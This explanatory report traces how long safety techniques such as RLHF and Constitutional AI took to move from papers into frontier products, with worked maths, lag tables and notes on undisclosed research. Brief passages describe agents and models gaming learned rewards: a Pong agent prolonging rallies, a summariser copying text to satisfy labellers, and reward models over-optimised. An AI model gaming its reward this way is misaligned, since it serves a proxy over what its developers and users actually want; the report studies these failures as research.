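# How long AI safety research takes to reach frontier AI developers, and what its adoption shows

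## What counts as adoption, and how is the delay measured?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction, or acting against the intentions of the people who run them. Some of this research produces techniques for training a model, testing it, or examining what happens inside it. The companies that build AI systems adopt some of these techniques, often years after researchers first describe them and occasionally before anyone has described them publicly. A technique's adoption lag is the time between its stated first publication and a developer's stated first use of it.

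The lag matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53*, 2025). The relative definition works for any year, but the models of 2021 and 2022, on which developers first used some safety techniques, fall far below California's fixed threshold.

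### From raw data to a released model

A language model starts as a large network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the developer then pre-trains the network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but the developer has not yet shaped how it should behave towards a user.

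Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward it for outputs they want and penalise it for those they don't. They test the model between rounds of training until they are satisfied with the results. They then add filters, tools and an interface, and release the product.

Safety techniques enter this process at different points. Four of them have left enough of a public trail to date:

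- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) belongs to post-training. People compare a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.
- Constitution-based training also belongs to post-training. A written set of principles guides an AI that criticises, revises or ranks outputs, or the developer teaches the principles to the model itself.
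- In pre-deployment capability testing, the developer or an outside body tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, before its release.
- An interpretability-based audit checks a model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct and aims match what its developer intended, by examining its internal computations as well as its outputs. Anthropic experimented with several such methods on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, among them attribution graphs, which trace how internal features lead to an output.

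Much of the evidence on use comes from system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, covers seven areas, including catastrophic risk, cyberattacks, alignment and general capabilities. It includes unflattering results, such as slightly more misaligned behaviour than in the earlier Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic wrote the card and ran most of the evaluations itself, and the same is broadly true of other developers' system cards.

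### Where the clock starts and stops

"First publication" and "first use" each have several defensible readings.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Start: first proposal | Someone describes the idea in public, perhaps without trying it |
| Start: first experiment | Researchers try it on any system, such as a game-playing program |
| Start: first demonstration on a language model | Researchers show it on the kind of model that developers now sell |
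| End: limited release | Some customers can reach a model on which the developer used it |
| End: default use | The developer uses it on the model that customers get unless they choose another |
| End: use by a second developer | A company other than the first adopter takes it up |
| End: legal requirement | A law obliges developers to use it or to report on it |

Three possible starting points and four possible end points give twelve ways to measure the lag for a single technique, and the results can differ by years. One example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI post-trained with RLHF to follow instructions. OpenAI announced in January 2022 that these models had become the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software reaches its models, after more than a year there in beta. The timeline in KubeDojo's *The Alignment Problem* places an early version on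 the service in January 2021, and it lists two candidate starting points: a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and a 2020 paper that applied the method to summarising text. The lag is about a year at most if measured from the 2020 paper to the early version, but between four and five years if measured from the 2017 paper to the default model. A reported lag therefore means little without its start and end dates.

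The right pair of start and end dates depends on the question. The first proposal is the right start for measuring how long an idea takes to become useful. The first demonstration on a language model is a fairer start for measuring how fast a company picks up a method that already works on its kind of product, since before that there was little to pick up. Default use is the better end date for measuring the public's exposure, because a limited release may reach few people. Use by a second developer is the only one of the four that tests whether a technique spreads. When the company that invented a method is also the first to use it, publication may have played no part in the adoption.

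Testing and audits need one more rule, because neither has to change the model. They count as being in production use when they inform the decision to release it, so a study of a model already on sale does not qualify. There are also two legal end dates, the date a law is enacted and the date a duty under it takes effect and becomes binding. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the National Law Review lists publishing a transparency report with each new frontier model among the duties already in force. None of these dates shows that a technique works well. Its maturity, meaning how far people understand it and can rely on it, is a separate matter.

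### Why public records mislead

The lag is negative when a developer uses a method before publishing it, as OpenAI did with rule-based rewards. In this method, the company writes explicit rules for how a model should respond to risky requests, an AI grades outputs against them, and the grades feed into RLHF. In its July 2024 announcement, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI said it had used the method "since our GPT‑4 launch", which was in March 2023. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) appeared as a preprint that November. The lag is therefore minus 16 months measured from the announcement, or minus 20 measured from the preprint. The date of first use comes from that one retrospective statement by OpenAI. Without it, an outsider would probably have dated first use to 2024 and recorded a lag of about zero.

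Developers may also announce a method without disclosing how much they rely on it. In the card for its September 2026 model, Anthropic states that post-training aimed to make the model behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution. The card's summary of the training process gives neither the procedure nor the share of post-training that involved the constitution. Anthropic also mentions there that paid workers help to improve the models through "preference selection", which suggests that human comparisons still play some role, though its size is unknown. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI on the preceding Claude models, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. For a training technique, the record therefore often shows little more than that the technique was in use by a certain date.

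Promises can also be mistaken for adoption. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy, while twenty had agreed to publish one. Even a published policy only commits a company to testing, so its date doesn't show when any test took place.

Widespread gaps in disclosure extend beyond language models to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers tried to fill in 1,350 fields of information about agents and found nothing public for 198 fields, or about 15%. The empty fields were concentrated in two categories, one of which was safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether an empty field means that the developer does not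 use a practice or that it has never mentioned it.

SB 53 fixes this unevenly. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, which they can do in a system card. The statute doesn't require transparency reports to cover training methods, so it creates a dated public record of capability testing but not of RLHF or constitution-based training. Developers may also redact trade secrets if they describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They send their assessments of risk from models they use internally to a state office, and those assessments are exempt from California's public records law.

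### Safety research that developers do not publish

*On closed-door AI safety research* is the fullest collection of evidence on unpublished work. The essay, by a participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, draws on public remarks, press reports and private conversations with current and former staff.

Current and former OpenAI employees give different accounts of how much of its safety work is published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it is not. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk is published. These statements may be compatible, since French-Owen was describing a large effort on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, while Gao was describing a smaller body of work on catastrophe. Gao also acknowledged that colleagues might feel more pressure. Steven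 Adler, another former employee, met resistance on a few projects that drew attention to existential risk, and an unnamed former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind's management had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo was not specific to safety, but former researchers told the newspaper that the company had grown wary of results that made its Gemini models look bad, including on safety. Two Anthropic researchers described a less restrictive approach, in which teams weigh the value of publishing against the effort, though some work still stays internal.

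This evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of people, several of them anonymous and some recalling teams or policies that no longer exist, and nobody has counted the unpublished work. The essay's author is confident that frontier developers keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why, and calls parts of the essay speculative. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also describes findings as "increasingly kept internal", but it cites a press report for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

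Companies' motives for not publishing matter because they bias the measured lag in different ways. The essay suggests that mundane reasons probably explain most of the silence. Writing a good paper takes time, and many improvements are too small or too close to engineering to merit one. Publishing some results could also help attackers or speed up rivals' models. The commercial motives are more speculative. A company might want to remain "the only safe lab", or to hold compliance methods in reserve for stricter laws. There is a precedent in self-driving cars, where interviewees in a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge. A company might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. Such a technique would be missing from any list of adopted or neglected techniques.

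Even a short embargo on publication distorts the measured lag. Suppose a company finishes a technique in January, puts it into a product in March and publishes it in July, and a rival adopts it in September. Measured from publication, the lag is minus four months for the inventor and two months for the rival, whereas measured from the completion of the research, it is two months for the inventor and eight for the rival.

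### Counting the techniques nobody has adopted

Even if every date were public and exact, the average of known lags would be too short, because it leaves out techniques that no one has adopted yet. In an invented example, developers adopt three of five techniques 3, 27 and 55 months after publication. The other two are still unused when the count stops, 60 and 90 months after publication.

The mean of the completed lags is (3 + 27 + 55) / 3, or about 28 months. This leaves out the two slowest techniques, whose lags are censored, meaning we know only that they are longer than 60 and 90 months. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool for survival times in medicine, includes them. It tracks the share of techniques still unused and, at each adoption, multiplies that share by the fraction of the remaining techniques that stayed unused.

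| Months since publication | Unused just before | Adopted | Share still unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 27 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 55 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |

The median lag is the first point at which the share falls to one half or lower, which is 55 months. After that the share stays at 0.40, because neither of the two remaining techniques is adopted. The increase from 28 to 55 months comes almost entirely from including those two techniques, not from using a median instead of a mean, since the median of the three completed lags alone is 27.

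With these numbers, one could find the median without the formula by ordering the five techniques by delay and taking the third. The formula is needed when an unused technique is recent. If the technique with 60 unused months had instead come out only 20 months before the count stopped, it would count among the five at month 3 but drop out before month 27. The share still unused would then fall from 0.80 to 0.53 at month 27 and to 0.27 at month 55. The median would still be 55 months.

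The estimate is imprecise because it rests on five cases; the standard error on the final 0.40 is about 0.22. The choice of cases matters even more. If we added two techniques that remained unused well past month 55, the share still unused would never drop below 4/7, or 0.57, and the median would be undefined. The estimate also assumes that an unused technique has the same chance of later adoption as others of its age, which is false if researchers have abandoned it for something better. At least one frontier developer has used each of RLHF, constitution-based training, capability testing and interpretability-based audits. Their lags show how long successful techniques took, and probably understate the delay for the field as a whole.

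Correcting for this would take a list of published safety techniques, used and unused, with dates for each. Repeated searches of the web and preprint servers found no such dataset, although researchers have measured delays across many cases in medicine and software. Two of the nearest works cover the output of research rather than its uptake. Strauss and colleagues sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers by the company or university that produced them, and Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed what three developers had published and what incentives they had to do more. *Frontier Lag* (2026) measures a delay in the opposite direction, which is how far academic evaluations trail frontier models. The median evaluation covered models about 10 points behind the frontier on a capability index that was rising by about 12.5 points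 a year, a gap of roughly ten months. The index in Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* is the closest in design. It records four dates for each documented AI failure, from first documentation to enforcement, but it measures how quickly governments respond, not developers.

Each technique's lag therefore has to be calculated from primary documents. The start dates come from papers, and the end dates come from release announcements, system cards and statutes.

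## How long did reinforcement learning from human feedback take to reach products?

The usual estimate is five years, from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method, to the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. OpenAI's documentation indicates that the company did not use reinforcement learning to train the InstructGPT models it offered in 2021 and for most of 2022, although many accounts describe InstructGPT as the first product to use RLHF. The InstructGPT lags calculated earlier therefore measure how long fine-tuning on human feedback took to reach products, a broader practice that arrived before RLHF did.

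### How the method works

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognise a good output but cannot write a rule that defines one. The version OpenAI developed for InstructGPT starts from a pre-trained language model and has three stages.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, paid labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different choice of synonym.

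The second stage gives the developer a measure of quality. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them. A labeller who ranks four answers supplies six pairs, and one who ranks nine supplies 36. The developer then trains the reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to minimise this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller did prefer that answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other one, in which case training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. Adding 10 points to every score would not change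 the prediction or the loss, because both depend only on the gap.

In the third stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, so a limited number of human comparisons can guide a much larger amount of training. For an answer y to a prompt x, the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty:

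R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the ideal model under this trade-off, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the ideal model gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and 7.4 times as often when β = 0.5.

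The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. As Stiennon's team weakened the penalty, summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model was giving higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

### From video games to instructions

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Instead, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agents and picked the better one. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed, and in one game the agent never got past the first level. The researchers also used 900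 comparisons to train a simulated robot, in less than an hour, to do repeated backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which no score existed.

In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and others in 2012 and 2014, and they present their own contribution as scaling it up to modern deep learning. Counting from 2012 would give a lag of about ten years to ChatGPT. Counting from 2017 is still more useful, because the earlier experiments involved far simpler tasks and reward models.

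In 2017, the team concluded that people had to keep supplying comparisons while the agent trained, which made the method harder to use later. In some tests, a program that knew the true score made the comparisons in place of people. When it compared only clips from the beginning of training, the agents exploited gaps in what the reward model had learned. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies.

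Ziegler's team followed that advice when it applied the method to language in September 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (roughly, the adjustable weights, whose number is a common measure of a model's size). Simple matters of style took little feedback. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote "positive and happy" continuations of a story that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

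Summarising was much harder. After 60,000 human labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons, which Ziegler and colleagues regarded as a warning sign. A trivial program that copied the first three sentences did slightly better than the model. The researchers suspected that labellers were looking for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. The training had successfully taught the model to meet the labellers' standard of quality, which differed from the researchers' own.

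A year later Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit summaries with larger models, 64,832 comparisons and much closer supervision of the labellers. This time people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explained some of their advantage, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

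The remaining step was to extend the method from one task to whatever customers might ask. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a set of models trained with the help of about 40 contractors. Training used roughly 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which has the same design. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples.

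Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but was no better on two tests of social bias.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and labellers who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. Supervised fine-tuning alone also beat GPT-3, and the version with reinforcement learning beat the supervised one about 73% of the time. Customers could therefore notice a large improvement from human feedback without any reinforcement learning, and for almost two years OpenAI offered them models trained this way.

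### Which products used it

OpenAI began a beta of InstructGPT with select customers in January 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*. A year later, it made InstructGPT the default for all API customers, a change Fortune (2022) also reported. In November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, another API model, and then ChatGPT. The table gives the lag in months from each of the four papers to each of these dates, and its last row gives OpenAI's training method.

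| Start | Beta, January 2021 | API default, January 2022 | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017: games and simulated robots | 43 | 55 | 65 |
| September 2019: first language tasks | 16 | 28 | 38 |
| September 2020: convincing summaries | 4 | 16 | 26 |
| March 2022: general instructions | −14 | −2 | 8 |
| Training method | Supervised, on demonstrations | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated outputs | RLHF |

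The January 2021 entry comes from a footnote in the 2022 paper, where Ouyang's team states that the earlier models on the API "were trained only using demonstration data". Outsiders took longer to establish the January 2022 entry. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the new default, names RLHF in its main text as the core technique for training InstructGPT. In a footnote, OpenAI says that the models on the API use "a similar but slightly different training method" and promises to describe it in a later publication.

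OpenAI described how it had trained its models in an index for researchers in late 2022. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) sets out the relevant entries. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the main InstructGPT models of 2022, with a method it called FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. For text-davinci-003, it used PPO with a reward model trained on human comparisons. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) classifies the models in the same way, though it probably relies on the same index.

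Scale AI, which provided human feedback for text-davinci-003, offers more direct support. In *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, it dates the model's release to 28 November and calls it a "true" RLHF model, unlike its predecessor.

FeedME uses human judgement, since labellers decide which outputs are good enough to imitate, but the model learns from a fixed set of approved answers. In RLHF, the model keeps producing new answers, and the reward model's scores change what it produces next. RLHF may still have influenced the FeedME models indirectly. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about this confusion, Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, said that the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models, but if some were RLHF models, the default models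 of 2022 learned partly by imitating their outputs.

The post's author had spent months telling dozens of people that RLHF caused the odd behaviour of text-davinci-002, and nobody had objected. A later thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning), accuses the company of lying, or at least being extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022. One reply accepts that OpenAI as an organisation did little to correct the misreading, but denies that it explicitly lied and notes that individual researchers did clear it up. The footnote supports the reply. But "slightly different" poorly describes a method that leaves out reinforcement learning, and anyone who relied on the main text would have dated the first default use of RLHF ten months too early.

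Only the last column of the table therefore applies to RLHF itself. The 43 and 55 months that other accounts might give are for supervised fine-tuning. ChatGPT also meets the stricter test of default use, because its users could not choose another model at launch. OpenAI trained it with the same methods as the InstructGPT in the research paper, with some changes to the data. People wrote both sides of a conversation, with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data.

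It took 65 months to get from a demonstration on games in 2017 to a mass product. This figure overstates how long OpenAI took to use a method that worked on language models. Counting from the 2019 paper gives 38 months, but the summariser in that paper had learned to copy. The lag is 26 months if counted from when the method first produced good summaries.

It is less clear how much customers gained from the change of method. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Leike's view that text-davinci-003 scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable". Scale AI had it and text-davinci-002 classify 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses as positive, negative or neutral. The new model was slightly less accurate with four examples in the prompt (87.2% against 91.6%), but its accuracy was more than 30% higher with none. It was also much better at rhyme, and its summaries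 were about 65% longer. Scale AI had an interest in showing the value of human feedback, but these results suggest that RLHF mainly made the model easier to instruct.

### Where the time went

Of the 65 months, 27 passed between the games paper and the first language paper, another 12 before the convincing summaries, another 16 before InstructGPT became the default, and another 10 before OpenAI released a model trained with reinforcement learning.

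Much of the early delay came from waiting for language models good enough to be worth training this way. Ziegler's team said its work built on recent advances in pre-training, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The API ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. So for at least the first 30 months, nobody could have built this product, however well RLHF worked. The wait doesn't explain everything, since other researchers had used human feedback as a reward for machine translation by 2018 and for dialogue by 2019. But those systems were narrow, and only a general model could use one round of human feedback to improve its answers on thousands of tasks.

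The human labour required also grew over the same period. Christiano's team put the cost of an Atari experiment at about 5 hours of labelling, or $36 at the American minimum wage, plus $25 of computing. InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or 4,000 times as much labour, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. Split equally among 40 people, that is about 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. A company could buy that labour fairly quickly, so the number of hours explains little of a delay measured in years.

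Learning to get useful judgements took longer. In 2019, when choosing from four Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with researchers only 46% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Stiennon's team gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout the project. Its labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because choosing from two summaries is easier than choosing from four, but the gap between labellers and researchers had closed. The team acknowledged that this quality took thousands of hours of labelling and a significant amount of researchers' time. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also tested applicants for the labelling work and kept those who did well.

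Engineering problems arose at the same time. Because the 2017 experiments had shown the value of fresh comparisons, Ziegler's system gathered labels, retrained the reward model and trained the language model all at once. A bug in any part stopped everything, and the team often discovered bad labels only after a training run had finished. The team proposed collecting comparisons in large batches and training between them, which Stiennon's team did a year later. Larger models caused further problems. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one specialised chip running for 320 days). For InstructGPT, the researchers found that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion parameters instead. Computing power was not the main obstacle by then, since fine-tuning InstructGPT took less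 than 2% of what OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

A general assistant also needed examples of what people would ask it, and few existed. Customers seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions, because it did not follow them well. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts, and OpenAI trained an early model on their demonstrations and released it. Customers who tried that model in the API's test interface then supplied most of the prompts for the later work, including all those for the reinforcement learning stage. The January 2021 beta therefore supplied data for the March 2022 paper, and collecting it took some of the 16 months before the new default. The table also shows negative lags because the research on general instructions depended on a product already in use.

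The final 10 months are the hardest to explain. OpenAI had InstructGPT models trained with reinforcement learning by January 2022, and reported their results in the same announcement that made the FeedME models the default, but it didn't say why it chose FeedME. Ease of engineering is a plausible motive, because supervised fine-tuning is simpler and more predictable than reinforcement learning, and FeedME could use human ratings that the company already had. If so, OpenAI adopted the data from its research on human feedback first, and the algorithm later, once it was practical.

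Weak commercial interest may have added to the delay. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant recalls an argument from before ChatGPT that if RLHF could make such a difference to products, people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it, though the participant may be misremembering the details. The same person calls RLHF "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the model index shows that OpenAI had also introduced a new base model, trained on code as well as text, and supervised fine-tuning on human feedback between the two. OpenAI's products therefore had some of the commercial value that people attribute to RLHF before they used RLHF.

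### RLHF in 2025 and 2026

Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still presents the three-stage procedure as the basic pipeline: train a model to follow users' requests, train a reward model on human preferences, then optimise the first model against the reward model. Lambert describes preference data as the engine of this kind of training and considers it hard to replace, because developers cannot write down a precise formula for what people want from a model. That reasoning applies most strongly to tone, judgement and helpfulness, and less to mathematics and programming, where software can often check whether an answer is right.

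Developers provide little evidence about their current models. OpenAI's rule-based rewards supplement human preferences with an AI's grades. Anthropic's September 2026 system card mentions paid preference selection, which suggests that at least one frontier developer still uses human comparisons in post-training. However, the reinforcement learning stage does not require human comparisons, since a reward model can learn just as well from comparisons made by an AI, as in some forms of constitution-based training.

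## How quickly did constitution-based training move from paper to product?

Anthropic described the first form of constitution-based training in December 2022. In March 2023 it released Claude, a chatbot it had trained that way. This three-month lag is much shorter than the 65 months between the first RLHF experiments on games and ChatGPT. But some customers had access to Claude before March, and Anthropic's training in 2026 differs considerably from the method it published in 2022.

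### How the 2022 method works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make a model harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. People still wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and judged which answers were more helpful. The method starts from a model that RLHF has already made helpful but not harmless.

In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful model names an app that does it. The researchers then tell the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, and it replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next they tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The researchers pair this revision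 with the original request, leave out the first answer and the criticism, and fine-tune a pre-trained model on the result.

The team ran four rounds of this for each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them written by a language model. Each round used one of 16 principles, picked at random. To keep the model useful, the team also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

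The criticisms were often inaccurate. In an example where the request was for advice on stealing from a grocery store, the second criticism described the revised answer as perfect. The fourth included a concern that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nobody had mentioned children. Even so, the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. With large models, asking for a rewrite without a criticism first made no noticeable difference to harmlessness.

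The second stage replaces human judgements of harm with an AI's, an approach called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Suppose the model from the first stage answers the wifi question twice. Answer A only refuses, while answer B explains the objection and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. A separate feedback model receives the question, both answers and one of 16 further principles, such as an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The researchers record the probability it gives each answer and rescale the two to total 100%. Probabilities of 0.15 for A and 0.45 for B become 25% and 75%, and those percentages are the label.

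A human label names only the better answer, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the reward model's two scores grows. With a graded label of 75%, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.75, a gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points. A doubtful judgement therefore produces only a small difference in reward. Bai and colleagues found that graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, its percentages came out close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the target gap to at most about 0.4 points. Without the limit, the final model learned to give more extreme responses.

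The team trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then ran reinforcement learning the same way as in RLHF.

### How it compared with human labels

Crowdworkers tested the method by conversing with two models at once and picking the better answer to each message. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, across 24 versions of the models. At 52 billion parameters, models from the full two-stage process were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for both qualities. The two-stage models were also almost never evasive. The first stage alone produced a model more harmful than the one trained on human labels.

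The comparison was not quite even. The workers who supplied the human labels simply chose the more harmless answer, which was often a flat refusal. The workers who judged the final models were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection when two answers were equally harmless. The human-labelled model had therefore learned a different standard from the one the judges applied, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that its training data probably rewarded evasiveness. On a separate measure of absolute harmfulness, based on answers to 64 hand-picked prompts, both kinds of model improved during training.

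Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from how easily a developer can change a written principle. Changing the standard behind human labels means collecting new labels. When the constitutional models became too harsh or accusatory, the team rewrote some principles to discourage this, and the answers seemed to improve. But with too much training, the models added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. In an April 2023 memo, Anthropic (2023) nonetheless presented the comparison with standard RLHF as a win-win.

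### When Claude first used it

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) dates Claude's general release to 14 March 2023 but does not name Constitutional AI. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations* had reported in January that Anthropic used the method to create the version of Claude then in closed beta. In May, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic Shares Details of Constitutional AI Used on Claude*, the company published principles that had helped to train Claude. The principles drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

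| Possible end date | Evidence that Anthropic used the method | Months from December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022: Anthropic finishes training the first Claude but holds it back | None | Not production use |
| Late 2022: closed testing with customers begins | Indirect, from the January report | About 0 |
| January 2023: the press describes the closed beta | Direct | 1 |
| March 2023: general release | Direct | 3 |

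The first row might show that Anthropic was using the method well before it published. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to continue safety testing instead of releasing it to customers. Amodei gave the same account on a podcast in February 2026, which NDTV covered. Neither account mentions how Anthropic trained that model. Given the number of experiments in the paper, the company must have been working on Constitutional AI for some time before December, but an early Claude might still have relied on ordinary RLHF.

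The second row is less certain. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI is guided by 10 secret foundational pillars of fairness* says the closed beta began in late 2022, so a few customers may have used a constitutionally trained model before the paper appeared. But Anthropic could have changed the model between then and January. The lag to limited release is therefore about zero, and at most one month.

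An earlier start date would lengthen all these figures. Bai's team describes several earlier methods of self-criticism and written feedback as very similar to its own first stage, and the oldest it cites dates from 2021. Counting from 2021 gives 15 to 26 months to the general release, depending on the starting month. But those methods lacked the second stage, which produced most of the improvement.

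Anthropic moved quickly because it had invented the method and didn't have to wait for the paper. It also already had a system for RLHF, human labels for helpfulness, and a collection of hostile prompts from earlier research. Constitutional AI changed only the source of some of the labels. The 8 months between the InstructGPT paper and OpenAI's first products trained with reinforcement learning are a fairer comparison than the 65 months for RLHF, since OpenAI had also solved most of the engineering problems by then.

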